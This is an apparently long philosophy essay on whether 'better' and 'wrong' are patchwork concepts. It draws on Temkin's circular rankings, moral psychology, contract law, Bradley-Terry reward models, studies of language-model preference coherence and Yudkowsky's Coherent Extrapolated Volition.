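| Life | Intensity of the added pain | Years it lasts | Intensity × years |
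|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 512 |
| 11 | 10.7 | 2,048 | about 22,000 |
| 22 | 0.9 | 4,194,304 | about 3.9 million |

By the first answer, each of the 22 lives is better than the next, so if "better than" is transitive, life 1 must be better than life 22. But by the second answer, life 22 is better than life 1, because a faint irritation is better than torture. The rankings therefore form a circle. Nobody lives for four million years, but Temkin says that similar arguments work when many people suffer at the same time.

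People seem to judge the lives by two methods. When two pains are about equally intense, they roughly multiply intensity by time. When one pain would ruin part of a life and the other would hardly affect it, they don't multiply. Like a patch, each method seems sound for the comparisons it suits. But a patch of "hard" applies to a class of things, such as steels, while each of these methods applies to a class of pairs. We multiply when comparing life 1 with life 2, but not when comparing life 1 with life 22. The invented circle of ceramic, bronze and plastic arose in the same way, because a different hardness test applied to each pair.

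On what Temkin calls the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations relevant to judging an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. On the rival Internal Aspects View, the goodness of an outcome depends only on its own features, so each outcome could in principle be given a number for how good it is. It would then be impossible for A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

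### Ways out of the circle

Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that three appealing ideas can't all be true: that "better than" is transitive, that a short pain is better than a much longer and slightly milder one, and that no amount of trivial pain is as bad as years of torture. He compares himself to a juggler who can't bear to lose any ball and keeps saving each one at the last moment.

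Total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their sum of well-being, give up the belief about trivial pain. For them, life 22 is far worse than life 1, as the last column of the table suggests. They can add that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about four million years, since nobody can imagine that long. Temkin replies that they must also accept that one lick of a lollipop each for enough people would outweigh an innocent person's years of agony and miserable death. Most people reject this, and he thinks they are right. But this is another intuition about enormous numbers, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusts such intuitions.

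One could instead reject a single step. If transitivity holds and life 22 is better than life 1, at least one of the 21 steps must be mistaken. We needn't know which, just as we needn't know which grain's removal means that a heap is no longer a heap. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of 21 independent judgements should be only about 34 per cent sure that all of them are right. But the judgements here are not really independent, because people accept all of them for the same reason. If that reason fails between life 8 and life 9, say, it is hard to explain what is special about that step.

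A third response is that "better than" is transitive by definition. Temkin reports that the philosopher John Broome holds this view, and that several other prominent philosophers once did. "Taller than" seems to work this way. If someone said that Ann is taller than Bea, Bea taller than Cleo and Cleo taller than Ann, we would think they had made a mistake or didn't understand "taller".

Someone who thinks "better" is a patchwork can accept much of this. The three crates, one of them in orbit, formed a circle only because "weighs more than" referred to mass in some comparisons and scale reading in others. Mass and scale reading each give a consistent ranking. Likewise, each notion of "better" could be transitive, and the circle of lives could arise because people move from one notion to the other. Broome's view would then conflict with Temkin's old conclusion but not with the idea that there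 are two patches.

Temkin grants that people may use "better than" for a relation that is transitive by definition. But he thinks another use matters more, in which one outcome is better than another if we have most reason to rank it higher, given everything relevant to comparing them. Whether such rankings can form a circle depends on what our reasons are, and no definition can settle that. This seems right, since a definition can't tell us whether to accept the torture.

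A review of *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions philosophers who question whether one state of affairs can be simply better than another, rather than better for someone. Their doubt doesn't affect the circle, because each life is better or worse for the person who lives it.

### Whether moral judgements have anything in common

"Wrong" might also cover several properties. In *The Disunity of Morality*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2016) compares morality with memory. Psychologists once thought of memory as one thing, but they now study remembering that a bat is a mammal separately from remembering seeing a bat yesterday. Perhaps they should treat moral judgements the same way.

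In *Are moral judgments unified?*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley (2014) consider six features that might unite all moral judgements and distinguish them from other judgements: their content, how they feel, their force, their form, their function, and the brain mechanisms behind them. They conclude that none of the six does this, and recommend that scientists study carefully defined groups of moral judgements instead.

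Some of the evidence comes from brain scans. *Is morality unified?* reports that people used distinct neural systems to judge physical harm, dishonesty and sexually disgusting acts. Brain activity differed much more robustly between these kinds of act than between acts of the same kind that people judged more or less wrong. But reading about an assault probably engages different parts of the brain from reading about a lie, even if the reader makes no moral judgement. And using different mechanisms doesn't prove that people are judging different things, since mercury and gas thermometers work differently but both measure temperature.

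Moral judgements also vary in how they feel. In *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, Sinnott-Armstrong argues that judgements about harm, hierarchy, reciprocity and impurity have no distinctive feeling in common. One proposal is that we experience every moral obligation as a demand, based on a sense of what is fitting. He thinks such proposals either leave out some moral obligations or are too broad to pick out anything peculiar to morality. He doesn't conclude from this that morality is subjective.

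Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, defends the opposite view, that moral judgment is a natural kind, meaning a category, such as a biological species, whose members have enough in common to support scientific generalisations. Kumar relies on experiments in which psychologists ask people about acts such as stealing or hitting someone, and about breaches of convention such as chewing gum in class. They ask how serious each act is, whether it would be wrong in other places and times, and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Even three-year-olds usually answer differently for the two sorts of act. In later studies, adults tended to say that when two people disagree about a moral question, one of them must be mistaken.

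Kumar concludes that people think of moral wrongs as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. In his view these features tend to occur together and reinforce one another, but a moral judgement needn't have all four. The psychologist Judith Smetana tested something like this by telling young children that an act with a made-up name, such as "piggling", was wrong both at home and at school. The children tended to infer that it was also serious, and wrong whatever anyone in authority said.

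Critics have looked for cases in which some of the features are present without the others. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and their colleagues found that people tend to think it is seriously wrong for naval officers to whip sailors today but was permissible 300 years ago. Kumar replies that the participants may have thought that the need for discipline overrode a general rule against harm, and that a few chosen exceptions don't disprove a tendency. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley imagine a teacher who tells a child to lie as part of a lesson about trust. Some people would say that the child may lie, which seems to make the wrongness of lying depend on authority. Kumar answers that the teacher's authority affects only what the child has to do to obey, and that people would think the duty to obey holds whatever other authorities say.

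These replies are reasonable, but Kumar admits a larger gap in the evidence. Most of the experiments concern harm and unfairness, but many people also moralise about loyalty, honour and purity. If these people don't think of disloyalty as serious, general, independent of authority and objective, that is a serious problem for his theory.

Even if the theory is right, it describes only how people think of wrongness, whatever acts they consider wrong. Kumar sets aside whether any property in the world corresponds to the concept. The four features could therefore explain why "wrong", unlike "bank", expresses one concept, while leaving open whether cruelty, lying and disloyalty are wrong for the same reason. A shared reasoning strategy plays the same role for "hard". Kumar's theory might also explain why we use one word for all moral judgements, which is unexplained if we claim only that they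 have nothing in common.

### When a contract begins

Legal terms are a useful intermediate case between engineering terms and moral ones. Brandom expects Wilson's account to fit them but doesn't work through an example. "Contract" would be a good one.

A contract normally requires an offer and an acceptance. When two people are talking in a room, nobody needs to ask whether the acceptance counts when it is spoken or when it is heard, but the question matters when they deal by letter. In 1817 some English wool dealers offered wool to a manufacturer by post and asked for a reply by post. They misaddressed the letter, so it arrived late. The manufacturer posted an acceptance the evening it arrived, but the dealers sold the wool to someone else before the reply reached them. The court decided for the manufacturer in 1818, and the case became the source of the rule that an acceptance by post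 counts as soon as it is posted.

Courts later extended the rule to telegrams. In 1955 the English Court of Appeal had to decide about telex, a machine that prints a message at the other end almost at once. The judges compared it with the telephone and held that an acceptance sent by telex counts only when it arrives. Someone who considers e-mail starting from letters and telegrams will notice that the sender gives the message to a carrier and can't be sure when it will arrive, while someone who starts from telephone calls and telex will notice that it usually arrives within seconds. The verdict depends on which cases they start from, as it does when people ask whether pitch is a solid.

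So the word has grown much as Wilson would expect, but it differs from "hardness" in two ways. A higher court can settle the matter for lower courts, whereas no engineer can decide by authority whether nylon resists wear. People can also often avoid a legal rule they dislike. For example, a firm can avoid the posting rule by stating in its offer that an acceptance must reach its office. One word can't establish Brandom's suggestion for law in general, and the suggestion is even harder to establish for "wrong", because no higher court rules on how to apply that word.

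### Whether truths about values fit together

Even without a court, we might use some moral judgements to correct others if they fitted together well enough. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, calls truths systematic if they are consistent, meaning that none contradicts another, and coherent, meaning that they support one another and we can infer some from others. In geography, for example, if New York is east of San Francisco, San Francisco must be west of New York.

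Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who places one x in a three-by-three grid. If we know that the x is not in the top or bottom row, and not in the right-hand square of the middle row, we can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. If we forgot that last fact, we could recover it from the others. Systematic truths also help to expose errors. A detective can catch witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because the story will eventually conflict with something she knows.

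Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can overcome gaps and errors in the text they learn from because all truths belong to one connected web. Queloz thinks this is less likely to work for values. His summary of *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* gives three reasons: there are many values, they can be incompatible, and some are incommensurable, meaning that we have no common unit for comparing them. He concludes that people can't leave as much of their practical thinking to such models.

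The three plans for the town's empty lot fit this description. Even if the residents know that the clinic would prevent the most illness and that the park would attract more people than the library, they can't infer which plan is best. This conflict may also be harder to resolve than the one about weight. The astronaut's two weights stop contradicting each other once we say which property each number measures, but the residents can say exactly what they value about each plan and still be unable to have all of it.

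Philosophers and psychologists who look for a unified moral theory see such conflicts differently. In *Moral psychology and the unity of morality*, Quigley (2015) starts from Jonathan Haidt's finding that political liberals base their moral judgements mostly on harm and fairness, while conservatives also consider loyalty, authority and purity. Quigley argues that these three matter morally only as far as they promote welfare, and that conservatives are implicitly committed to this view. If so, some conservative moral judgements are mistaken by conservatives' own standards.

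Schein and Gray's *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017) unifies moral judgments around perceived harm, which people see when an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The theory allows for many values because people perceive harm in different things. But if damage to a body, a family's honour and a person's purity all count as harm, then "harm" may itself be a patchwork. Morton goes further in *The disunity of the moral* (1996), arguing that natural facts about human action make it impossible to derive a single best moral code.

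Physicists unified the concept of temperature even though early thermometers disagreed, which is a good reason not to give up too soon on a unified moral theory. But physicists could check their thermometers against the flow of heat. If a moral theory conflicts with a judgement, we need some further reason to think that the judgement is the mistaken one.

### What could correct the word "wrong"

If an engineer judges hardness by the wrong test, her chute may wear out within a month. It is less obvious what happens to people who misapply the word "wrong".

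The philosopher Richard Boyd, a moral realist, defends a kind of view on which, as Kumar describes it, a moral term means whatever property it refers to, and a causal and historical chain connects the two. "Water" is the usual comparison. People who knew no chemistry referred to H₂O, because that was what they drank and washed in. In *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, Brogaard and Slote (2022) argue against the moral version, which they call Cornell realism. Its supporters hold that moral properties are natural properties that causally regulate how we use moral words.

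Such regulation might work as follows. Suppose the property behind "right" is whatever helps people to live well together. A navy that whips its sailors may find that they desert or mutiny, and over several generations, people who see the results may come to call whipping wrong. The property would then correct people's use of the word, though far more slowly than a worn chute corrects an engineer. The property need not be simple, since for Boyd a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together and sustain one another. If parts of the cluster occurred separately in some society, some speakers might use "right" for one part and others for another, so the word could be a patchwork even on Boyd's realism.

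Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They imagine a planet exactly like ours, except that a different property is connected with its inhabitants' moral words. Suppose an Earthling says that dog fighting is wrong and a visitor from Twin Earth says that it isn't. If "wrong" simply refers to the property connected with it on the speaker's planet, they are talking about different properties and don't disagree. But it seems obvious that they do. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't get their meaning in this way.

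The same thought experiment gives the opposite result for "hard". If engineers on Earth meant resistance to dents and those on Twin Earth meant resistance to wear, one group could call a steel hard and the other could call it not hard without disagreeing, and any argument would end as soon as they compared tests. But arguments about "wrong" don't seem to end when people discover that they use the word for different properties. The COMPAS dispute also continued after both sides had said exactly what they meant by "fair".

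The intuition about Twin Earth may be less widespread than Horgan and Timmons assume. In a study that Kumar describes, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people in the United States and Singapore about a man who killed his child because he found the child unattractive. Participants thought this was wrong, and usually said that anyone from their own culture who disagreed must be mistaken. They were less likely to say so about a member of a remote Amazonian warrior culture, and less likely still about a strange alien. But the study asked whether someone must be mistaken, and two people can disagree even if neither is mistaken. The objection also doesn't depend on aliens, since Horgan and Timmons use an older example in which missionaries and cannibals have moral words for different properties and still seem to disagree about eating people.

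Kumar explains such disagreements without appealing to a shared property. He thinks both sides are asking whether something is wrong in a way that is serious, general, independent of authority and objective. That may well be what they disagree about, but it gives neither side a way to find out who is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes an anti-realist position on which there are no moral facts to find out and moral disagreements are only clashes of sensibility. On this view, the pressure to change how we use moral words comes from people. Someone who approves of whipping may change her mind when she sees it done, or when she notices that she would object to the same treatment herself. But if she feels no conflict, she has made no mistake that others could prove. Her use of "wrong" would also fail one of Haueis's conditions for a sound patch, because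 it would not refer to a property that helps to describe or explain anything.

Realists and anti-realists can agree that facts correct some moral judgements. If a captain thinks that whipping is harmless because his sailors soon recover, a doctor can show that he is wrong about their recovery. Realists and anti-realists still disagree about whether anything could show that he gives the sailors' pain too little weight.

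### Reaching one decision

A steelmaker can print a Brinell number and a wear rate on the same data sheet and let the buyer choose between them. But the captain must either whip a sailor or not, and the court in 1818 had to decide whether the wool dealers had broken a contract. The engineer with the chute also needs one answer, but she can get it from her purpose, because the lining has to withstand grit. People who ask what they should do are often asking which purpose to serve, so they can't use a purpose to choose among the notions of "better".

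People can reach a single decision about what to do even if no single property lies behind "should", so the need for a decision doesn't show that there is such a property. They can vote, draw lots or accept a judge's ruling. A court can settle who wins a contract dispute without uncovering some deeper fact about when contracts begin.

But decisions made in these ways may not produce a consistent ranking. Temkin describes a buyer who chooses among seven cars by comparing two, keeping the better one and comparing it with the next. Six comparisons are enough to find the best car, but only if "better than" never forms a circle. The residents' preferences among the town's three plans do form a circle, since they prefer the clinic to the park, the park to the library and the library to the clinic. If they start by comparing the clinic and the park, they will end up with the library, but if they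 start with the park and the library, they will end up with the clinic.

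## Fitting one utility function to inconsistent judgements

The town could ask every resident about every pair of plans, then calculate the scores that best fit all the answers. The order of the comparisons would then no longer decide the winner. This procedure always produces scores, even when the answers favour plan A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### From comparisons to scores

Statisticians often use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that each option has a score and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one option over the other. If A has the score a and B has the score b, then

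P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95 per cent. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

Suppose 75 per cent of the residents prefer the clinic to the park, and 75 per cent prefer the park to the library. Scores that put the clinic 1.1 above the park and the park 1.1 above the library fit these answers. The clinic is then 2.2 above the library, so the model predicts that 90 per cent of the residents prefer the clinic to the library. If they do, the scores fit all three results. If only 60 per cent do, no scores fit all three, so the computer finds the closest fit and the remaining discrepancy is treated as chance.

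Companies that make chatbots use comparisons in much the same way. They pay people to compare pairs of replies, then train a program called a *reward model* to give higher scores to the replies people chose. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that Bradley-Terry models underlie this method. Unlike the town's three scores, a reward model's scores also cover replies that nobody has compared, so any mistake in the scale affects those replies too.

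Suppose that a third of the residents care most about illness and rank the plans clinic, park, library. Another third care most about how many people will use the site and rank them park, library, clinic. The rest care most about cost and rank them library, clinic, park. Each resident is consistent, but two thirds prefer the clinic to the park, two thirds the park to the library, and two thirds the library to the clinic. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses three raters with these rankings to explain how averaging can create circular preferences.

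The Bradley-Terry model gives all three plans the same score because residents chose each plan equally often overall. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, though two thirds of the residents favoured one plan in each pair. The scores alone don't show whether the residents had strong and conflicting views or no views at all.

Choosing a different formula doesn't help, since no set of scores can represent a circle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for reward models, but doesn't establish how often circles occur. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for them in rankings of language models on an exam with 57 subjects, using measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as votes on which of two models was better. It found at least one circle in 51 of the subjects. But the search tried every set of three measures and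 counted a subject if any set produced a circle, so the result shows that circles are easy to find but is weaker evidence of how common they are.

One person who uses several criteria can face the same problem as the voters in such examples, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. A resident who accepts all three notions of a better plan, and prefers one plan to another when it wins on two of them, will have the same cycle of preferences as the town.

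### What the scores leave out

Jiang and colleagues devised a way to measure how much of people's judgements a set of scores fails to capture. They record each comparison as an amount, such as "B beats A by 3", and choose the scores by *least squares*, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between each recorded amount and the difference between the two scores.

They then split the judgements into three parts that add up exactly to the original. The scores reproduce the first part. The second part is inconsistency among three options. For example, if B beats A by 2 and C beats B by 1, then C should beat A by 3, and any other amount is inconsistent. The third part is consistent within every triple that people have compared in full, but inconsistent around some longer loop.

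Suppose people compare four options only in a ring. B beats A by 3, C beats B by 1, D beats C by 1, and D beats A by 1. The best-fitting scores are 0 for A and 2 for each of the others.

| Comparison | Judged lead | Lead in the fitted scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C over B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D over A | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The leads from A to D by way of B and C add up to 5, but people who compared D with A directly put D ahead by only 1. Least squares spreads the difference of 4 evenly over the four comparisons. A search for contradictory triples would find none, because no triple has had all three of its pairs compared.

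B, C and D have the same score, although people's rankings were consistent, with D first, then C, B and A. Only the amounts conflicted, and fitting them erased part of the order. If B had beaten A by 5 instead of 3, the scores for A, B, C and D would have been 0, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, which reverses the order of B, C and D.

These results depend partly on the use of least squares. The leads could instead represent shares of people, with 95 per cent preferring B to A and 73 per cent giving the expected answer to each of the other questions. The Bradley-Terry scores would then be about 0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, which preserve the order but imply that only 58 per cent prefer C to B.

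Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the leftover part with every ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". A small leftover means the scores summarise the judgements well. In the ring, the squares of the judged leads add up to 12. The scores account for 8 and the leftover for 4, a third of the total, which is large.

Applying this method to patchwork concepts goes beyond the work of Jiang and colleagues, who do not discuss patches. A ring like this could arise if people judged each pair by whichever notion of "better" suited it, as with the ceramic, the bronze and the plastic. Each judgement could then be correct by its own notion. The surplus of 4 would come from adding amounts that measure different things, like adding a rise in Brinell number to a rise in wear resistance.

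The method can also help to locate such a shift. Suppose people compare A with C and put C ahead by x. The triple A, B and C then has a surplus of 4 − x, and the triple A, C and D has a surplus of x. These always add up to 4, so no answer can remove the inconsistency, but the answer determines how it is divided between the triples. If x is 4, then A, B and C fit together, and we should ask whether people used a different notion when they compared D with the others. The formal rules for passing conclusions between patches don't help with this. But we can't learn from the arithmetic what the notions are.

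Temkin's 22 lives form a larger ring. If people compare each life only with the next, and then the last with the first, no three lives have all been compared with one another. Suppose that 95 per cent give the expected answer to each of the 22 questions. Least squares and the Bradley-Terry model then both give every life the same score, so two years of torture is rated exactly as bad as four million years of an extra mosquito bite each month. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts an even split on all 22 questions, although nearly everyone gave the same answer to each.

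An inconsistent set of judgements can still support a rough ranking. Jiang and colleagues imagine a large group of gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer any of the last three foods to any of the first three. If most of the inconsistency lies in small circles of preference among closely ranked options, the scores reliably rank only options that are far apart. Hardness rankings are likewise reliable for materials as far apart as the steel file and the copper coin.

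### Whether the remainder is error

Discarding the part of the judgements that the scores don't fit does no harm if that part consists of mistakes. A surveyor who measures the three angles of a triangle and gets 181 degrees in total is right to adjust them, because the true angles must add up to 180. But Jiang and colleagues warn that circles in rankings needn't be errors and may be "an inherent characteristic of the data". The Bradley-Terry model treats every departure from the scores as chance.

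Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we could not find out which it is, however closely we watched people. They imagine a program that can predict exactly what a person would do in every situation. To infer what she wants, it has to split her behaviour into a *reward function*, which describes her goals, and a *planner*, which represents the reasoning and bias that turn those goals into actions.

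Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning. Perhaps she wants to get up early but is weak-willed, or perhaps she wants to sleep late and sets the alarm out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because for any goals we choose, there is a planner (a way of turning goals into actions) that would lead a person with those goals to do exactly what she does.

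The simplest explanations of her behaviour are absurd, so we can't just accept the simplest one. In one, she has no goals and her planner lists her actions. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. In a third, she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action available. These explanations are barely more complicated than a description of her behaviour, while a sensible explanation also has to specify her biases. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which all her goals are reversed and her planner pursues the opposite of each goal.

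This second result is less secure than the first, because how simple an explanation is depends on the computer language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language but acknowledge that nobody has settled what that means. Even so, it is hard to avoid their conclusion that inferring goals from behaviour requires *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. We would still need such assumptions if we asked the woman what she wants, because her answer is more behaviour, and we have to decide whether to trust it. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some of these assumptions.

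The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the option with the higher score more often, and depart from it at random. If we assume instead that people sincerely apply several notions of "better", the same answers are evidence of several scales. We can test particular versions of either assumption, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their model of random slips. But a failed test rules out only that model of error, and someone can always propose another.

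Many economists judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which similarly assumes that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context. When psychologists found that people's choices do depend on context, a common response was to treat the effects of context as mistakes and work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach, arguing that it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

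The resident who accepts all three notions of a better plan has preferences that form a circle. To purify them, an economist would have to work out which plan the resident would choose if she made no errors. But the resident knows all the relevant facts and has applied each notion correctly. Removing any one of her three preferences would break the circle, and correct reasoning doesn't determine which one to remove. The economist would have to assume that the resident already had a single underlying ranking, and Infante and colleagues think there is no reason to believe that.

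*On the Econ within*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, clarifies whom it criticises and accepts that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach. A later article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends a version of purification that does not assume an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. One can then describe purified preferences as ones that fit together, without claiming that they were hidden in the person all along. I think this answers the objection about the inner agent, but it is less useful for finding the resident's goal, because several coherent rankings lie equally close to her judgements.

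### Language models as a test

Language models learn from human writing, in which people use "better" in many different ways. If a model's choices still fit a single scale, those uses may be less fragmented than they seem. By a model's "preferences", researchers usually mean only which options it picks.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models with 500 descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average score and an amount of random variation, choosing the values that best predicted the answers.

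The scores fitted larger models' answers better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with the quarter expected if a model answered at random. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models develop coherent value systems.

They also used the scores to calculate how much of one good a model would exchange for another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. An exchange rate like this means something only if it is about the same whether calculated directly or through other goods. Similarly, if changing dollars into yen and then into euros gives a different result from changing dollars directly into euros, there is no single set of prices.

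Later work has confirmed the fit but questioned its importance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. On average, the fitted scores predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, but the models' stated preferences did not reliably affect how they behaved. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Yamin and colleagues compared what models say they prefer with what they choose when they act, and found only moderate coherence. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's preferences among countries shift with the setting in which people use it, as we would expect if the model followed different patches in different settings.

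A low rate of circles is also compatible with a patchwork. Any sensible notion of "better" puts a fall in global poverty above a kayak, so most triples drawn from such a varied list will be easy to rank. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1 per cent rate would mean around 200,000 circles. Testing whether the notions conflict requires options that are close rivals.

Chawla and colleagues used such options, asking seven models to compare pairs from lists of 50 items. Two lists called for judgement about which of two jokes was funnier or whom a runaway car should hit. The others were factual, about the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms. In the car dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but it sacrificed the old woman to save the athlete.

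They tested whether one scale with random noise could produce such patterns. If the noise is the same for every item, a model that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 60 per cent, must pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models broke this rule on nearly all the lists, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. The rule doesn't quite apply to the method of Mazeika and colleagues, who let the noise differ between outcomes. But their method still can't produce a circle in which each option beats the next more than half the time, because it gives each option one average score.

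Chawla and colleagues then tried a mixture model, which picks one of several consistent rankings at random and answers by it. It usually predicted unseen answers at least as well as a single ranking did. When they fitted it to human answers about the runaway car, they got three rankings. One accounted for 59 per cent of the answers and favoured children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26 per cent and favoured people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The third accounted for the remaining 15 per cent.

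The factual lists show that a mixture of rankings can result from error as well as from conflicting values, and the statistics look the same in both cases. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but the mixture for the model DeepSeek-R1 14B included two rankings that put it third and a more common one that put it 41st out of 50. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, which we can check against the census, so these were confused beliefs about Denver.

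The evidence for mixtures is also disputed. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's bodies. They matched the wrongs roughly for seriousness and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option rather than collecting many answers.

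In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers formed a single ranking. This is far better than chance, since coin tosses would produce a ranking of seven principles only about once in 416 attempts, though Wasson and colleagues regard it as weak. The model favoured every answer in the ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent in just 8 sets. Only 13 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings. A mixture can't produce every sort of circle, because each ranking in it must disagree with at least one answer in the circle. In a circle of three, for example, the probabilities of the three answers can add up to at most 2, as they do in the town where two thirds agree on each pair.

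This result conflicts less with Chawla and colleagues' than it appears to. A mixture can predict answers better than one ranking even when a set fails the test for a mixture, because a set fails if its probabilities fall even slightly outside the allowed range. Wasson and colleagues also ran the models without letting them reason before answering, so the results may not hold for models that do.

When they averaged each model's probabilities over its twelve sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's separate sets. So pooling can make inconsistent judgements look orderly, and it can also turn consistent rankings into a circle, as it did with the town's residents. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of presentation before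 they looked for circles.

Averaging over the order of presentation is easy to defend, because which wrong comes first has nothing to do with how bad it is. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of circles in 26 of 30 cases, which looks like simply a defect. Averaging over different stories about disloyalty is harder to justify, because it assumes that disloyalty is the same quantity in each. Wasson and colleagues leave it to experts in ethics to decide whether a ranking should change with the story.

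Even a perfectly consistent model would tell us little about the human word "better". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) stresses that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees consistent choices, so any consistency must come from somewhere else. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models come to have similar scores because of the text they learn from. But developers also train chatbots to get high marks from a reward model, which puts every reply on one scale. Some of the consistency in a chatbot's answers may therefore come from that scale rather than from the people whose judgements it was meant to summarise.

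## Proposals for deriving a goal from inconsistent values

A reward model's single scale discards any part of people's judgements that doesn't fit it. Researchers in AI and economics have suggested other ways to turn inconsistent judgements into something a machine or a government can act on. People could reflect until they agree, or a program could weigh their wishes and add them up. An economist could keep only the comparisons that hold in every context. A society could keep its patches as they are and make rules for the borders between them, or it could forbid its machines to act where the patches conflict. Nobody designed these proposals with Wilson's patches in mind, so testing them on patchwork concepts again goes beyond his own claims.

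### Reflecting until people agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early plan for making very powerful AI systems safe, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a system should work out the volition of humankind. A person's *volition* is what they would choose if they knew better. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B.

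The system would start from a detailed model of each living person's mind. It would predict what each of them would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up for longer alongside everyone else. It would then act where these wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point, not a way to get a finished list of values. It could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favored something else.

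Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's wishes become. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. A strong and clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 per cent, and it would take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he thought that may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecake we have. He soon moved these rules out of the core of his plan because he worried that they would make it too hard to correct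 the programmers' first attempt.

More knowledge settles Fred's case because he already has a definite wish and is mistaken only about where the diamond is. The resident with three notions of a better plan has no such mistake to correct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that if some facts about the world can't determine what we should want for its own sake, all of them together can't either. One of his characters, Francene, prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she loses money by swapping tickets. He supposes that she would give up these circular preferences if she thought about her losses. But, like the resident, she could resolve the conflict by giving up any one of the three, and her losses don't determine which.

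Carlsmith also objects that different routes of reflection may lead to different values. A novel free of falsehoods and bad logic might turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will think it opened her eyes, while an altruist who has only heard about it will consider it brainwashing. To say what an altruist would value after ideal reflection, we have to decide whether ideal reflection includes the novel. We can't leave that to her ideal self, because we don't yet know which self that is. Her approval of the process afterwards wouldn't settle it either, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

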